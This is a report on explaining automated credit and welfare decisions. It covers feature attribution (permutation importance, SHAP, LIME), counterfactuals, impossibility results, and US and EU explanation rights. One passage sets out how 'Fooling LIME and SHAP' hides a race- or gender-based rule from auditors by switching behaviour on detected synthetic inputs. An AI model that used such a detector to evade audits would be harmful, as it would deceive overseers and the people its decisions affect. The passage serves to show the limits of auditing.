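| I | 0–25% | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert |
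| III | 51–75% | At least one expert |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts, with independent reports |

A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points can deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a welfare model with 90 risk points has a score of 53%, which puts it in level III. If the department earns 62 safeguard points, enough for the deduction, the risk score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the model moves to level II.

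The department must publish the peer review or a plain-language summary before it launches the system. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests giving reviewers the source code, performance results, information about the data and, where possible, access to the model. Reviewers assess this material but don't necessarily reproduce the results. The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, although the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest.

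The duty to explain decisions also grows with the impact level. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department with a system at the lowest level had to publish only a general explanation of common results. At higher levels, it had to explain the main factors, the data and the criteria to each person it refused. The current peer-review guide still describes a duty to give people a meaningful explanation and a way to challenge the decision when a department denies them a service or benefit.

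In the 2023 version, the rules on access to code applied at every impact level. Departments had to publish custom code that the government owned, with exceptions, such as for secret data. For proprietary software they bought, they had to obtain a copy of every version they used and keep the right to test it, or have outsiders audit it, for an investigation or court case. A Canadian court should therefore be less likely to face the problem in *Loomis*, where only the vendor knew how the score worked. The current questionnaire's instructions still refer to access for testing, and advise departments to consult their lawyers about trade secrets that might restrict it.

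The questionnaire can understate the risk of opaque systems because departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, a department that never found out how a vendor's model works can therefore score lower than one that investigated and reported a problem. If the lower score keeps the system in level I, no peer reviewer will check the answers.

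## Computing which variables influenced a decision

A Canadian department that has to tell a person the main factors behind a refusal must first identify those factors. Anyone can read them off the formula of a short points system, but finding them in a neural network or a set of 500 decision trees requires applying a separate method to the trained model. The usual choice is feature attribution, which gives each input variable a share of the output.

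A variable's influence on the model overall can differ from its influence on a single decision. Missed payments may matter most across the bank's 200,000 old loans but play no part in the refusal of someone who has never missed one. A recent bankruptcy is so rare that it hardly affects the model's overall accuracy, but it may determine the outcome in nearly every case where it appears. Rotterdam's list of variables and their relative importance described the whole model, so a welfare recipient couldn't have learned from it why the city was investigating her.

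### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures influence on the model overall. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a version that they call model reliance. At the bank, it would take four steps:

1. Run the trained model on past borrowers whose outcomes the bank knows, and measure its average error.
2. Shuffle the income column, so that each borrower gets the income of another borrower chosen at random. Leave all the other columns alone.
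3. Run the same model on the shuffled records, without retraining it, and measure the error again.
4. Divide the new error by the old one.

If shuffling the income column raises the model's error from 0.08 to 0.12, the model's reliance on income is the ratio of the two, 1.5. A value of 1 means shuffling made no difference to the error. The analyst can also shuffle several columns together, such as race and sex, to measure reliance on the whole group. The result shows that the model predicts worse without the right incomes, but not whether a high income raises or lowers the score.

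Some analysts instead delete the income column and retrain the model. This shows whether the bank could do without income data, but not how much the current model relies on it. If other variables carry the same information, the retrained model may do just as well, even though the current one relies heavily on income.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a single model output among the input variables. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earn together.

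Suppose a lender scores applicants and requires at least 35 points for approval. An applicant with ordinary income and job tenure scores 50, which is the baseline. Low income alone lowers the score by 10 points, as does short tenure alone, but together they lower it by 40. An applicant with both therefore scores 10, and the lender refuses her.

The share of the 40-point loss due to her income depends on which problem one adds first. The Shapley method calculates that share for every possible order and averages the results.

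| Order | Loss from low income | Loss from short tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 (from 50 to 40) | 30 (from 40 to 10) |
| Tenure first | 30 (from 40 to 10) | 10 (from 50 to 40) |
| Average | 20 | 20 |

Each variable gets a share of −20, and the two shares add up to the difference between 50 and 10. For *n* variables, the share of variable *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(S with *i*) − *v*(S)].

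The sum runs over every set S of variables other than *i*, and |S| is the number of variables in S. *v*(S) is the score when the model has the applicant's real values for the variables in S and baseline values for the rest. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before *i*. With two variables this fraction is always ½, so income's share of the score is ½ × (40 − 50) + ½ × (10 − 40) = −20.

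### Why a share is not advice

The applicant would get the loan if she fixed either problem. With a normal income, only her short tenure would count against her. That lowers her score by 10 points, so she would score 40, above the required 35. But she might read a problem's share as the number of points she would gain by fixing it. She would then expect a normal income to raise her score only from 10 to 30, and wrongly conclude that she has to fix both problems.

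Other models could give her the same score and the same two shares, with quite different consequences.

| | One problem alone costs | Both together cost | Share of each | Score after fixing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 20 | 40 | −20 | 30 (refused) |
| The lender's model | 10 | 40 | −20 | 40 (approved) |
| Either problem is enough | 40 | 40 | −20 | 10 (refused) |

The shares divide the difference between her score and the baseline, and they are correct for all three models. But she can't learn from them what to change. To find that out, the lender has to change her file and rerun the model.

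*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) turns this into two tests. A variable is necessary to the extent that changing it alone flips the decision, and sufficient to the extent that the decision stays the same when everything else changes. Low income is necessary but not sufficient for the refusal under the lender's model, and sufficient but not necessary under the model in the bottom row. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) argues that these facts are more informative than Shapley values, which summarise them only indirectly.

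### How SHAP estimates the shares

With forty variables, the exact formula needs the score for about 1.1 trillion sets. Most models also can't produce a score when some of the variables are missing. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is a family of methods for getting around both problems. The version for any kind of model, Kernel SHAP, works roughly like this:

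1. Choose a background group, such as 100 past applicants. Their average score is the baseline.
2. Pick some of the applicant's variables at random and keep her values for them. Fill in the rest with the values of people from the background group, run the model on each of these mixtures, and average the scores.
3. Repeat this for several hundred or several thousand different selections.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the average scores from which variables were her own. Its coefficients are the estimated shares.

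The fit in step 4 gives most weight to selections that contain only one of her variables or all but one. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values when the program tries every selection. LIME, a slightly older method, also fits a linear formula to the model's outputs for altered versions of the applicant, but it sets the weights by a rule of thumb based on how similar each version is to her.

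Some models have shortcuts for calculating the shares. Tree SHAP calculates them directly for decision trees. For a linear model whose variables are independent, each share is the variable's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is that they are the only shares with three properties: the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, a missing variable gets a share of zero, and a variable's share never falls when the model changes so that the variable contributes more. These are sensible rules for dividing up a total, but none of them concerns what would happen if the applicant changed her income.

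### Searching for a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation does describe a change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of someone who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. Their program searches for an altered applicant *x′* who reaches the target score and is as similar as possible to the real applicant *x*. It minimises

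λ × (score of *x′* − target)² + distance between *x* and *x′*.

The search uses the same technique as training a neural network, except that it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the inputs:

1. Start from a random applicant.
2. Change her variables in small steps, each of which makes the total smaller.
3. If the score is still too far from the target, increase λ, so that missing the target counts for more, and continue.
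4. Repeat from other random starting points. Keep the closest result, or report several to give the applicant a choice.

The distance measure has to make pounds comparable with years. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each variable by how much that variable typically differs from its median, then add up the results. If incomes typically differ from the median by £8,000 and tenure by two years, then £6,000 more income is a distance of 0.75 and three more years in the job is 1.5, so the program would report the income as the smaller change. Using this measure also tends to leave most variables unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

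The counterfactuals depend heavily on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the program suggested grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, because it counted a one-point change in grade average the same as a one-point change in exam score. With the scaled distance, the suggestions were plausible. For two of the five students, the program changed the exam score and also changed their race from black to white. It never changed the race of the white students. The counterfactuals revealed that the network's predictions depended on race.

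In the lender's case, a search could find both solutions, a normal income or a longer tenure. But the calculation holds everything else constant, and in practice other variables may change too. Someone with a low income and a long tenure who moves to a better-paid job loses the tenure. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out such links because an accurate causal model is difficult to build and people can check their files for mistakes without one.

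Counting how often each variable appears in counterfactuals is a poor substitute for attribution. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) warns that the count can include variables that the search changed but that did not affect the decision.

### Correlated variables and the choice of baseline

Shuffling values and filling them in can both produce combinations that no real person has. If the bank shuffles ages, a 22-year-old may be recorded as having spent thirty years in the same job. The model wasn't trained on such cases, so its predictions for them may be unreliable, but they still affect the measured influence of age.

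Fisher and colleagues suggest shuffling a variable only among people who match on the others, so that every combination stays realistic. This measures how much the model relies on information that only that variable provides. With forty variables, however, hardly any two borrowers match exactly, so the analyst needs further assumptions about how the variables are related.

SHAP has a similar problem. Lundberg and Lee define the shares using realistic combinations, but their practical method usually treats the variables as independent. Neither choice is entirely satisfactory. Suppose every applicant has either both an overdraft and a card balance or neither, and a model subtracts 20 points for the card balance and ignores the overdraft. If SHAP fills in the two variables independently, it correctly gives the card balance −20 and the overdraft nothing, but the calculation uses applicants with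 only one of the two, who don't exist. If SHAP fills in only realistic combinations, the card balance can be inferred from the overdraft, so each gets −10. An applicant would then be told that her overdraft counted against her when the model never used it.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single variables can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated variables, and that giving a share to the whole group can work. At the bank, this would mean one share for "existing debts" instead of separate shares for the overdraft and the card.

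The baseline can change the sign of a share. Suppose a linear score gives one point for every £1,000 of income, and the applicant earns £24,000.

| Background group | Average income | Share of her income |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | £32,000 | −8 |
| Approved applicants | £40,000 | −16 |
| Applicants in her occupation | £20,000 | +4 |

All three shares are correct, but a bank that reports one without naming the comparison group gives an incomplete explanation. It could also choose the group that makes its decision look best.

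### The impossibility theorems

The gap between shares and consequences in the lender's two-variable example is general. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate effects of its variables, each variable's share depends only on that variable's own effect. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each variable along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

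If income is a model's only input, completeness alone fixes income's share as the applicant's score minus the average score. Someone who scores 40 when the average is 50 gets a share of −10. The share is −10 whether another £1,000 would raise her score, lower it or make no difference, because it depends on how the model scores people with quite different incomes. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any behaviour near the applicant can be combined with any share by adjusting how the model scores people very different from her.

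The theorem applies to any rule that uses shares to decide between two possibilities, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower the score. Each possibility has a model on which the rule is least likely to give the right answer. The theorem is that the probabilities of a right answer on these two models add up to at most 1. A coin toss also reaches 1, with a probability of ½ on each model.

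The result requires a class of models flexible enough to include piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks are. It also requires variables that can take more than a few values and a baseline that includes people unlike the applicant. It doesn't apply to linear models, where the shares give the right answer. Because it is about the worst case, it doesn't settle whether attributions work for the models people actually train.

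Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions could show if raising a variable would increase a model's output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that variable. They used eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one of credit applications) and three of images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and checked the attributions for 20 examples per network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME sometimes did much better on tables, as did simple gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the inputs. No method did well on images.

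Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's overall result for patient survival. Their theorem shows that this inference isn't safe in general.

One recommended approach is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on enough altered inputs to find out. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and an auditor wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in one variable can move the output by 1%. According to the formula proposed for this approach, five random trials would detect this 92% of the time. For ten variables that may all change together, it takes about 20,000 trials, which is still practical for a bank's model. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the approach works for specific questions but not for exploring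 a large model.

### Models built to give innocent explanations

A builder can also mislead attribution methods on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, using the fact that both methods run the model on artificial people. They put three parts together:

1. A biased rule that decides only by race or, for the credit data, only by gender.
2. A harmless rule that uses an irrelevant variable.
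3. A detector, trained to distinguish real records from the artificial ones that LIME or SHAP creates.

The system applies the biased rule to any record the detector classifies as a real person's, and the harmless rule to all others. LIME and SHAP rely mainly on artificial records, so their explanations mostly reflect the harmless rule.

| Data | Biased variable hidden from LIME | Biased variable hidden from SHAP | Decisions matching the biased rule (SHAP version) |
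|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime in 1,994 US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit, 1,000 borrowers | 91% | 85% | 80% |

"Hidden" means that the race or gender variable no longer came first in the explanation. The model built to fool SHAP applied the harmless rule to some real people because its detector misclassified them as artificial, while the version for LIME copied the biased rule perfectly. The builder also has to know which method the auditor will use, since the models that fooled LIME didn't fool SHAP.

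This is a serious problem for a regulator who sees only the explanations. But the system still discriminates against real people, so an auditor who compares the decisions for different groups in real records, as the journalists did in Rotterdam, would notice the discrimination. An auditor with access to the code would find the detector. Researchers have also proposed more robust explanation methods, such as *SHLIME* (2025).

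### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even an honest bank could have ended up with a different model. The Rashomon set is the set of models that predict about equally well on the same task. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher and colleagues define the set as all models of a chosen type whose expected error is at most ε above that of a reference model:

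error of *f* ≤ error of the reference model + ε.

"All Models Are Wrong, but Many Are Useful" suggests reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a variable across all models that predict about equally well, instead of a single figure. The method was tested on COMPAS, whose formula is secret, by building models that predicted its violence scores for 3,373 defendants in Florida. Among models with an error no more than about 10% above the reference model's, reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. So every model of this type within that error limit relied more on the second group of variables than any of them did on race and sex. The conclusion applies to COMPAS only if at least one of these models relies on the variables as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check.

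*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that ranges like these can change when the data change slightly, and proposes a more stable version. Fisher and colleagues leave calculating the ranges for neural networks as an open problem. A large Rashomon set may contain a model that people can read.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, March 2026) measured how often explanations of individual decisions differ between models. Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets from medicine, finance, criminal justice and other fields. Training each with three different random seeds produced 360 models. In 68% of the test cases, all five models gave the same answer. For these cases, the study ranked the variables by their SHAP shares and compared the rankings of every pair of models, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

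In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rankings had a correlation below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree ensembles but only 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. Across 20 of the datasets, 76.8% of pairs differed in at least one of their top three variables. A tree ensemble and the logistic regression both rated one group of COMPAS defendants high risk, but the tree ensemble ranked prior convictions first and the logistic regression ranked age first.

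A further experiment included neural networks:

| Models compared | Average correlation | Substantial disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Tree-based and neural | 0.51 | 48.8% |

Thackshanaramana's explanation is that trees can represent interactions, such as the extra penalty for having both a low income and a short tenure, while a linear model has to spread the effect of an interaction over separate weights. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why neural networks disagree so much with each other.

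The study's comparison of two tree ensembles shows little about whether different tree models agree. With identical training data on 20 datasets, two ensembles with different random seeds agreed perfectly, with a correlation of 1, while a tree ensemble and a logistic regression disagreed substantially in 61.9% of cases. The ensembles used XGBoost, which makes no random choices under its default settings, so the two were probably the same model.

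The logistic regressions were also less accurate, averaging 79.2%, about three percentage points below the tree ensembles. Models that give the same yes or no can still give different scores, and SHAP explains the score. The main study used Tree SHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the regression, which may account for some of the gap in correlation between the two kinds of pair. With LIME, that gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08.

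SHAP could still be right about every model, since two models can reach the same decision in different ways, just as two loan officers can. But an explanation describes the model the bank happened to choose, and can't establish what makes a borrower risky. A bank could even choose, among equally good models, the one with the explanations it would find easiest to defend.

### How accurate attributions are now

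On real data, nobody knows each variable's true share of the influence on a decision. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, May 2026) therefore tests methods for estimating these shares on artificial data generated from known formulas. The paper also introduces a new method, AGOP-IxG, which filters out directions in which the model's output rarely varies. Each dataset had 5,000 records and 20 variables, of which only five or six mattered. Katakam, who works at the consumer finance company Credit Karma, trained neural networks on the datasets and checked whether each method's top five or six variables were the right ones. Random guessing would find 25% to 30% of them.

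| Formula behind the data | SHAP | LIME | AGOP-IxG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 80% | 92% | 90% |
| Curved effects, some interactions | 52% | 42% | 51% |
| Mostly interactions | 48% | 37% | 52% |

When the formula included curved relationships and interactions between variables, SHAP found only about half of the relevant variables and gave 41% to 50% of the total attribution to variables that had no effect. AGOP-IxG gave such variables 24% to 40% and ran hundreds of times faster.

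These figures may make the methods look worse than they are. The "true" shares describe the formula that produced the data, not the network trained on it. On the two harder tasks, the networks fitted their training data perfectly but got only 84% to 85% of new cases right, so they may have been using some of the irrelevant variables. Katakam also defined the true shares by multiplying each variable's value by the formula's sensitivity to it, which is close to how AGOP-IxG works, whereas Shapley values measure something else. All the models were neural networks, so the results may not apply to the tree ensembles that many lenders use.

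Katakam also tested the methods on real census and credit card data by removing the variables that each method ranked highest overall, retraining the network, and measuring how much accuracy it lost. All five methods did about equally well. So attributions seem more dependable for finding the variables that matter across a whole dataset than for explaining one person's result.

### What the methods do reliably

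A defender of attribution could reply that most of these failures come from using it for the wrong purpose. Shapley values measure what they are defined to measure, and a bank that wants to know what would change a decision can test that directly. Lundberg and Lee recommended explanations partly because they help developers improve a model, and a method can be useful for that without being right every time.

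If a program reads a blank income field as zero, an engineer who looks at the SHAP shares of refused applicants might notice a few with a very large negative share for income, open their files, find the blank fields, and correct the program. If SHAP had assigned the large share to the wrong variable, she would have lost an hour of work.

Finding a forbidden variable works in a similar way. In experiments by Slack and colleagues, LIME and SHAP both identified race as the most important variable when the biased rule was not disguised. This was an easy test because race was the only variable the rule used. In a real credit model, the warning sign might be a large share of the score attributed to postcode, which can be a proxy for race. The bank would then check whether postcode predicts race among its applicants and whether the score actually depends on postcode.

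An attribution that gives race little weight is weak evidence that race did not influence the decision. Its influence may be spread over postcode, employer and shopping habits, each with a small share, or the model's builder may have hidden it. Attributions are therefore more useful to people who can investigate further, such as engineers and auditors, than to an applicant who sees only a list of variables.

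Thackshanaramana suggests a way to tell which individual explanations are more dependable. Before choosing a model, the bank trains several and, for each applicant on whom they agree, averages the correlations between the models' SHAP rankings. When this average was above 0.7 for four models, a fifth model agreed with the explanation 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same datasets as the results, so a bank would have to check them on its own records. It could then have a person review the less dependable cases instead of issuing an automatic list of reasons.

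## Telling affected people which variables counted

Once a bank has worked out which variables lowered an applicant's score, it still has to tell the applicant. American lenders have done this since the 1970s, usually in a letter that lists a few short phrases such as "length of residence". European law gives applicants a broader right to an explanation of how the decision came about, but courts have only recently begun to settle what that right includes.

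### From a score to a list of reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires an American lender that refuses credit to send the applicant an adverse-action notice. Regulation B, a rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out the details. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives the lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to send the notice. The notice must either give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. The reasons must be the principal ones and accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender can't simply write that she failed to reach its minimum score.

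The rule doesn't require a specific number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must name a principal factor, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see why it is relevant.

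The CFPB's official comments describe two ways to pick the reasons from a credit score. Suppose a lender's score adds up points for four factors, and an applicant needs 100 points but has 76.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 24 | 30 | 6 | 44 | 20 |
| Debt | 17 | 28 | 11 | 31 | 14 |
| Time in job | 15 | 24 | 9 | 23 | 8 |
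| Time at address | 20 | 19 | −1 | 20 | 0 |

The first method compares her with applicants who only just passed. If the lender gives two reasons, they are debt and time in job. The second method compares her with all applicants, and the two reasons become missed payments and debt. The CFPB accepts both methods and any other that produces substantially similar results.

Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, which isn't true of a neural network or a set of 500 decision trees. A lender with such a model needs an attribution method. Shapley values are a natural choice because, for a simple points score, they reproduce the gaps in the table, with a minus sign for each shortfall. The background group is either the applicants who just passed or all applicants. The rule doesn't specify which methods are similar enough for models with interactions. An applicant with a low income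 and a short time in her job could also be told both reasons without learning that fixing one would have been enough.

The reasons must cover the whole decision. If the score alone doesn't settle an application and a loan officer then refuses it, the notice has to include reasons from both the score and the officer's assessment. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that uses a credit agency's score to disclose that score and up to four (sometimes five) key factors behind it. Those factors explain the agency's score, so they don't replace the lender's reasons for refusing.

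### What survived 2025 and 2026

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they had to give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithm was too complex for them to identify any. In a second circular, CFPB (2024), it said that lenders using AI could not tick the nearest item on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if that item didn't accurately describe why they had refused someone.

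The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency's statement that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final".

The withdrawal did not change Regulation B. The CFPB did amend the regulation in April 2026, effective 21 July, but the three main changes listed in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) don't concern the notices. In August 2026 the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still had the same text on reasons, with no exception for complex models. A lender that uses a neural network therefore has the same duty as before, but the CFPB no longer explains how that duty applies to AI. The sample forms also remain, and "proper use" of them satisfies the duty to give reasons, according to the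 copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. Ticking an inaccurate reason would still conflict with the rule on accuracy.

In one of the amendments, the CFPB removed the provisions that supported claims of disparate impact, in which a lender's neutral-looking rule harms one group more than others without a good enough justification. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. An applicant who recognises such a proxy among the reasons in her notice now has less federal regulation to support a challenge.

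Colorado will soon require more than Regulation B does. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027, banks in the state must show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. An applicant in Colorado should then be able to see which payments the bank thinks she missed, whereas under the federal rule she may learn only that missed payments counted. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

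### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a woman, called CK in court papers, a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to this information.

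The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to withhold further information. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found that she couldn't understand from this how the agency had arrived at the score. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, concluded that the agency had done its duty, although the agency had sent CK nothing new.

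CK challenged the city's refusal before a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert said the agency should disclose at least the personal data used, the formula, the value it had assigned to each of her factors, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check that this information was accurate, the agency should also provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK had reason to be suspicious, because the information she had received showed that her credit standing was very good.

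The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the judges held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. They reasoned that the right to an explanation exists to help people use their GDPR rights to contest certain automated decisions and give their own point of view, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons.

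For the same reason, the agency can't satisfy the law just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. Neither would be concise and intelligible enough. Even with the whole algorithm, CK might have been no better able to argue her case. But a model's complexity doesn't excuse its owner from explaining it. The judgment leaves open whether a very short formula, such as a score with four factors, might be intelligible by itself.

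The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed in 2017. For example, the agency might tell her that she would have passed with a different address. The judgment doesn't settle how many such changes the agency must report or who chooses them. If the agency chooses, it could report a change in income and omit a change in postcode that would embarrass it.

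If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much CK may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the judges found it incompatible with the GDPR. The procedure could also partly solve CK's problem of checking the agency's account. She has no general right to see other people's scores, but an authority that holds the material could compare them.

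### SCHUFA and the newer rights

CK's right applied only if there had been an automated decision, and Dun & Bradstreet could have objected that it only supplied a score. The Court of Justice had already dealt with this objection in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could end up with nobody to ask, because the lender doesn't know how the score works and the agency can say that it didn't refuse the application. The Court had put CK's case on hold until it decided the SCHUFA case.

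The lender in the SCHUFA case got its score from an outside company. It is less clear whether a decision counts as automated when a bank builds its own model and a loan officer usually follows the result.

For consumer loans, the EU's recast Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 largely avoids that question. Article 18(8), as Górski (2026) describes it in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The applicant can then ask for a clear explanation of the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision, give her own view, and ask the lender to review its decision. The directive requires member states to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026.

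Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions in other fields too, including hiring and public benefits. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. A person who considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides this right, so Górski concludes that people refused credit have to use the directive instead. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year, so the date may have changed.

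| Source of the right | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | A lender refuses credit, with or without a model | The principal reasons, but not how or why they counted |
| GDPR, Article 15 | An automated decision significantly affects someone | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A lender's assessment involves automated processing | The logic, risks and effect of the processing, and a review |
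| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation uses certain high-risk AI, and no other EU law gives the right | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

### Do accurate explanations help people understand?

These laws require truthful explanations on the assumption that they help people understand the decision better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by giving people explanations that varied in accuracy.

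Each participant saw a series of jagged curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into class A or class B. The class depended on one stretch of the curve, which contained an added peak (class A) or an added valley (class B). This stretch was hard to find without help because random peaks and valleys of similar size surrounded it. The researchers highlighted part of the curve as an explanation, in the style of a feature attribution, and the participant had to predict the class.

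The researchers used no real AI. They had assigned the classes themselves, so they knew the correct explanation and could make it worse by exact amounts. They moved the highlight sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch that mattered.

The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, practised on 20 curves and learned the right answer after each one. They then predicted another 20 without feedback. Guessing would give 50% correct.

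| Accuracy of the explanation | Participants | Correct predictions | Could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Participants whose explanations were 100% correct did clearly better than those whose explanations were 70% or 55% correct. The difference between the 100% and 85% groups could have been due to chance, and there was no meaningful difference between the 70% and 55% groups. If this holds more generally, a bank that improves its explanations from poor to mediocre may not help its applicants.

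Even perfect explanations helped only some people. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many others did little better than guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. The highlight showed participants where to look, but they still had to work out which feature mattered there. An adverse-action notice leaves a similar gap when it lists "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant's was too long or too short. Most people will guess that correctly, but with "age of automobile" it is harder to guess whether the car was too old or too new.

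The participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group. Participants' ratings of the explanations were consistently related to their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, and even then the relationship was not strong. A bank would therefore learn little about whether refused applicants understood its letters by asking them if the letters were clear.

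Baer and colleagues chose abstract curves so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Loan applicants know what a missed payment is, so they may get more out of an imperfect explanation. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the worst ones were useless or misleading. Participants had to predict the model's answers, whereas a loan applicant may want to know whether the bank was wrong about her.

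### Why an explanation may not prove a mistake

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual explanations can't answer that question. Most research on explanations is about recourse, which means helping an applicant change her circumstances so that she gets the loan next time. Someone who contests a refusal needs evidence that the bank should have approved her as she was.

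The bank can be wrong in two ways. Suppose it lends to anyone whose probability of repaying is above 91%, which corresponds to its 9% cut-off for default. The refusal is "normatively incorrect" if she would in fact have repaid, since the bank's aim is to lend to people who repay. Nobody can observe this when the bank decides. The refusal is "epistemically incorrect" if her true records *x* justified a loan, meaning that

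P(repays | *x*) > 0.91.

The bank doesn't know this probability either. It has only its model's estimate, based on records that may contain mistakes.

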